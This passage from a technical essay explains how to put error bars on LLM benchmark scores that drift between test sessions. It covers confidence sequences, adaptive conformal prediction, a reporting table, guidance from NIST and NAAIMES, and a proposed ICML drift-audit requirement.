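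The tester should investigate a miss, as GUM-6 recommends for any unexpected disagreement. The cause may be the drift model, a new judge or a broken test script. If the tester then changes the drift model, the count has to start again, because the sessions that prompted the change can't also be used to test it.

### Confidence sequences for a running average

Some statistical methods, such as the confidence sequence, give intervals without a drift model. An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid at a sample size that the tester fixes in advance. A tester who recalculates it after every session and stops when the result looks good will be wrong more than 5% of the time. A confidence sequence gives an interval for every sample size, with a 95% probability that all of them contain their targets.

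Waudby-Smith, Arbour and colleagues (2021), in *Time-uniform central limit theory, asymptotic confidence sequences, and anytime-valid causal inference*, derive a version for means that change over time. Its target is the running average, (μ₁ + μ₂ + … + μₜ)/t, where μᵢ is the expected score of answer i given the answers before it. The interval is the average score so far, plus or minus

(σ/√t) × √( 2(1 + 1/x) × ln( √(x + 1) / α ) ), with x = tσ²ρ².

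Here α is 0.05 for a 95% sequence, and σ² is the average variance of an answer around its own expected score. The constant ρ, which the tester chooses in advance, determines the sample size at which the sequence is tightest. An ordinary interval has 1.96 in place of the long square root.

In the eight-session series, each session has 1,000 answers and a sampling noise of 0.6 points, so σ is 19 points. If the tester chooses ρ to make x equal 8 after eight sessions, the half-widths are:

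| Sessions | Ordinary 95% interval (points) | Confidence sequence (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | ±1.2 | ±2.2 |
| 4 | ±0.59 | ±0.92 |
| 8 | ±0.42 | ±0.64 |
| 52 | ±0.16 | ±0.27 |

Checking the results after every session therefore requires an interval at least one and a half times as wide. This interval allows the expected score to rise, fall or jump in any pattern. Its main mathematical condition is that the tester's estimate of σ² converges to the right value, and its guarantee is only approximate until the sample is large. *A lower confidence sequence for the changing mean* (Mineiro, 2022) constructs a lower limit that is valid at every sample size, which the tester can turn into a two-sided interval if scores have a fixed minimum and maximum.

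The running average is a useful measurand for a leaderboard that summarises all its results so far, but it isn't the current score. After week 7, the sequence gives 79.0 ± 0.64, or 78.4 to 79.6, although the last three sessions all scored below 78. The interval also covers only the sessions that took place, not the days between them or week 11.

Keeping only the range where all the intervals overlap is a common shortcut, but it makes matters worse when there is drift. It assumes that the expected score never changes, so that the true value lies in all the intervals at once. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences (2018)* advises against this when the target may change. In the eight-session series, the overlap has shrunk to 79.5–79.6 by week 7, which looks very precise but is well above the recent scores. Another session at 77.4 would leave no overlap. That would be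 a good sign of drift, but anyone who took the shrinking range as an error bar would already have been misled.

### Adaptive conformal prediction

In conformal prediction, the tester makes the interval for the next session's score wide enough to have contained about 95% of past forecast errors. This works if the errors are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. With n past errors, even an interval as wide as the largest one has a guaranteed coverage of only n/(n + 1), so a 95% interval requires at least 19 past forecasts. The eight-session series provides seven one-week forecasts, enough for 87.5%.

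An update breaks exchangeability because errors after it tend to be larger. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, respond by adjusting the width after every forecast. Let α be the miss rate that the tester wants, such as 0.05, and let αₜ be the rate that the method aims for at forecast t. After each result, the rule is

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

where errₜ is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise. A miss lowers the next αₜ and so widens the interval, while a hit narrows it slightly. The step size γ sets how strongly the method reacts.

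Gibbs and Candès tested the method on stock-market volatility with a target coverage of 90%. Of the 12 stocks they examined, they show four for which a method with a fixed α clearly failed. For Fannie Mae, the US mortgage company, it failed during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive method's coverage over two-year windows stayed within the range that chance would produce, and the method also worked well for the other eight stocks.

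The method's guarantee needs no assumptions about how the scores change. After T forecasts, the observed miss rate differs from α by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (Tγ).

The bound shrinks slowly. With the γ of 0.005 that Gibbs and Candès used and a starting α₁ of 0.05, a tester needs 3,820 forecasts, or 73 years of weekly sessions, before the bound guarantees a miss rate of no more than 10%. Setting γ to 0.05 cuts this to 400 forecasts, or a little over a year of daily sessions.

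But a large γ makes the widths unstable. With γ = 0.05, one miss lowers αₜ from 0.05 to 0.0025, and a second in a row lowers it to −0.045. The method then gives an infinite interval, which for a test score means 0–100%. Each hit adds back only 0.0025, so αₜ takes 18 more sessions to return to zero. With γ = 0.005, it would take eleven misses in a row for the rule alone to widen the interval that far, so the method responds slowly to an update.

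The guarantee also applies only to the long-run average, not to any particular date. Intervals of 0–100% on nineteen days and an empty interval on the twentieth would also give a 5% miss rate. The method can therefore miss in the week after an update, when a reliable interval matters most, without violating its guarantee. It also predicts a session's observed score, including sampling noise, and can only learn from forecasts that a later session has tested.

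Adaptive conformal prediction therefore suits an automated test that runs daily for years. A tester who has data from eight weekly sessions and needs an estimate for week 11 still has to choose and justify a drift model.

### What to report

Readers can judge that choice only if the report describes it. The table shows a complete entry for the eight-session series, with an invented model name and dates.

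| Item | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Measurand | Expected accuracy on a fixed list of 500 questions on 21 December 2026 (week 11) |
| Model | Snapshot example-model-2, through the provider's own API, with medium reasoning effort |
| Sessions | Eight, weekly from 5 October to 23 November 2026, with each question asked twice |
| Scores (%) | 81.0, 80.2, 80.6, 78.4, 79.0, 77.6, 77.8, 77.4 |
| Test conditions | Same judge, prompts and software version throughout |
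| Sampling noise | 0.6 points per session, from the repeated questions |
| Between-session variation | τ = 1.3 points; changes persist from week to week |
| Drift model | Equal weights on a straight line and on one step with possible further updates (one per seven weeks on average, typical size 2.5 points) |
| Result | Mean 76.5%, u = 2.1 points, 95% interval 73.5–81.4% |
| Alternatives | Random walk with uncertain q: 73.5–81.5%. Line alone: 73.5–76.4%. Step with no further updates: 77.5–78.6%. |
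| Forecast check | Week 7 forecast from weeks 0–4: no drift failed, the line and the step passed. Too few forecasts to confirm the width. |
| Expiry | After 21 December 2026, or earlier if the provider announces an update, a change-detection alarm goes off, or the judge or test software changes |

The report should list sampling noise and τ separately because readers use them differently. Someone comparing this model with another given the same test on the same day needs only the sampling noise, while someone deciding whether to rely on the model in December needs the whole interval. If the report gives only a combined figure, neither reader can tell how much a larger test would help.

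The alternatives show how much the interval depends on judgement. Here, a reader who is confident that the provider won't update the model again can use a much narrower one.

An interval from a drift model with possible updates also needs an expiry condition. The step model gives a 44% chance of at least one further update by week 11. Once the tester learns that an update has happened, that probability becomes 100% and the published interval no longer reflects what they know. They can recalculate the interval with the update included, or preferably run another session.

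### Official guidance

Official guidance covers much of this format, but it covers uncertainty within a session more fully than uncertainty between sessions. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from a network whose members include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union, tells evaluators to record the model version, the provider, the exact version of the test code and all the settings. It also tells them to keep full logs of the model's answers and the judge's grades so that answers can be regraded later. Results should come with a standard error, a confidence interval or a Bayesian equivalent.

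NAAIMES also warns that a provider's configuration changes can degrade a model in ways that total scores don't reveal. It recommends running the exploratory set, a suggested two to five questions for early experiments, and comparing the results with published scores. Even with five questions, the binomial formula gives a standard uncertainty of 18 percentage points at 80% accuracy, so the comparison would catch only a gross fault. An evaluator who wants to detect a drop of a few points needs hundreds of questions or one of the cheaper change-detection tools.

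NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces AI 800-2, a draft set of voluntary practices that was open for comment until 31 March 2026. According to ExecutiveGov, the draft recommends confidence intervals or standard errors. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft draws on NIST's general guide to measurement uncertainty and identifies two sources of variance that add together: randomness in the model's answers and the choice of test questions. The draft also notes that an analysis may leave out other factors, such as the prompt format.

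Between-session variance would fit naturally as a third source. The Princeton researchers, who ran every task five times in a study of 14 models, want evaluators to report a similar quantity, the variation between runs, and to stop treating a single run as proof of reliable capability. Evaluators would have to spread those runs over time to capture drift as well.

The statistical model that Keller and colleagues recommend could accommodate sessions too. They use generalized linear mixed models, which describe the log odds of a correct answer as a sum of effects, and they demonstrate the approach with 22 models on three benchmarks. It often gives narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averages do. A tester with repeated sessions could extend it by writing the log odds for question i in session j as

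θ + bᵢ + sⱼ,

where θ is the model's overall level, bᵢ is the effect of the question and sⱼ is the effect of the session. The variance of sⱼ is then τ² on the log-odds scale. This version assumes independent session effects, so a series with a persistent decline, such as the one above, needs a trend, a step or a random walk in place of sⱼ. Keller and colleagues also want evaluators to disclose the assumptions behind their statistical model, which for repeated tests should include the drift model.

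*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report that draws on three workshops and 87 papers, treats drift as an unsolved problem. It lists detecting drift and the overhead of long-term tracking among the barriers to monitoring. One workshop participant described recording uncertainty as "extremely important and underappreciated, in fact, ignored". Others wanted thresholds for how far performance can move before someone has to act. The expiry condition in the table partly provides such a threshold. The report leaves open how often to retest, but a practical answer for each test is the time it takes for the interval to become too wide to support a decision.

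### The proposal for drift audits at ICML

*ICML Should Treat Hosted LLM APIs as Versioned Dependencies*, a 2026 position paper, would make some of this compulsory for research papers. ICML, the International Conference on Machine Learning, would require a small "drift-audit artifact" from any paper whose main claims rely on a hosted model. The artifact would contain:

- a few probes that check whether basic behavior has stayed the same, such as the format of an answer, the use of a tool or the refusal of a request
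- a machine-readable record of where the results came from
- a script that anyone can rerun later to look for changes, at a limited cost.

Under the proposal, providers would also version their models' behavior and publish machine-readable lists of changes. The expected benefits are that results would replicate more reliably and that researchers would find the cause sooner when a replication fails.

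The probes would be a good trigger for an expiry condition. They would complement an error bar but couldn't replace one because, like other change-detection tools, they wouldn't measure the change in score. A model could lose three points of accuracy while still formatting every answer correctly and refusing the same requests, so rerunning the probes and finding no change could give false reassurance.

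The obvious objection is the burden on authors. Participants in the workshops that Rao and colleagues describe worried about the cost of monitoring, the shortage of qualified staff and the paperwork. Small academic groups may feel all three more than companies do. It is also unclear who would maintain the script after publication, and no script can test a snapshot that the provider has withdrawn.

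Some parts are much easier than others, though. Recording the model identifier, settings and session dates takes minutes, and the cheapest change-detection methods cost a few dollars a year. Estimating τ needn't require more answers, because a tester can spread the same number over several sessions. It does take time, and an author with a deadline in ten days can't collect eight weekly sessions. A sensible rule would require the record from everyone, and repeated sessions only from authors whose conclusions depend on the score staying the same after the test. Authors without repeated sessions could still publish a score for the test date, with an error bar for sampling noise and no claim about later performance.
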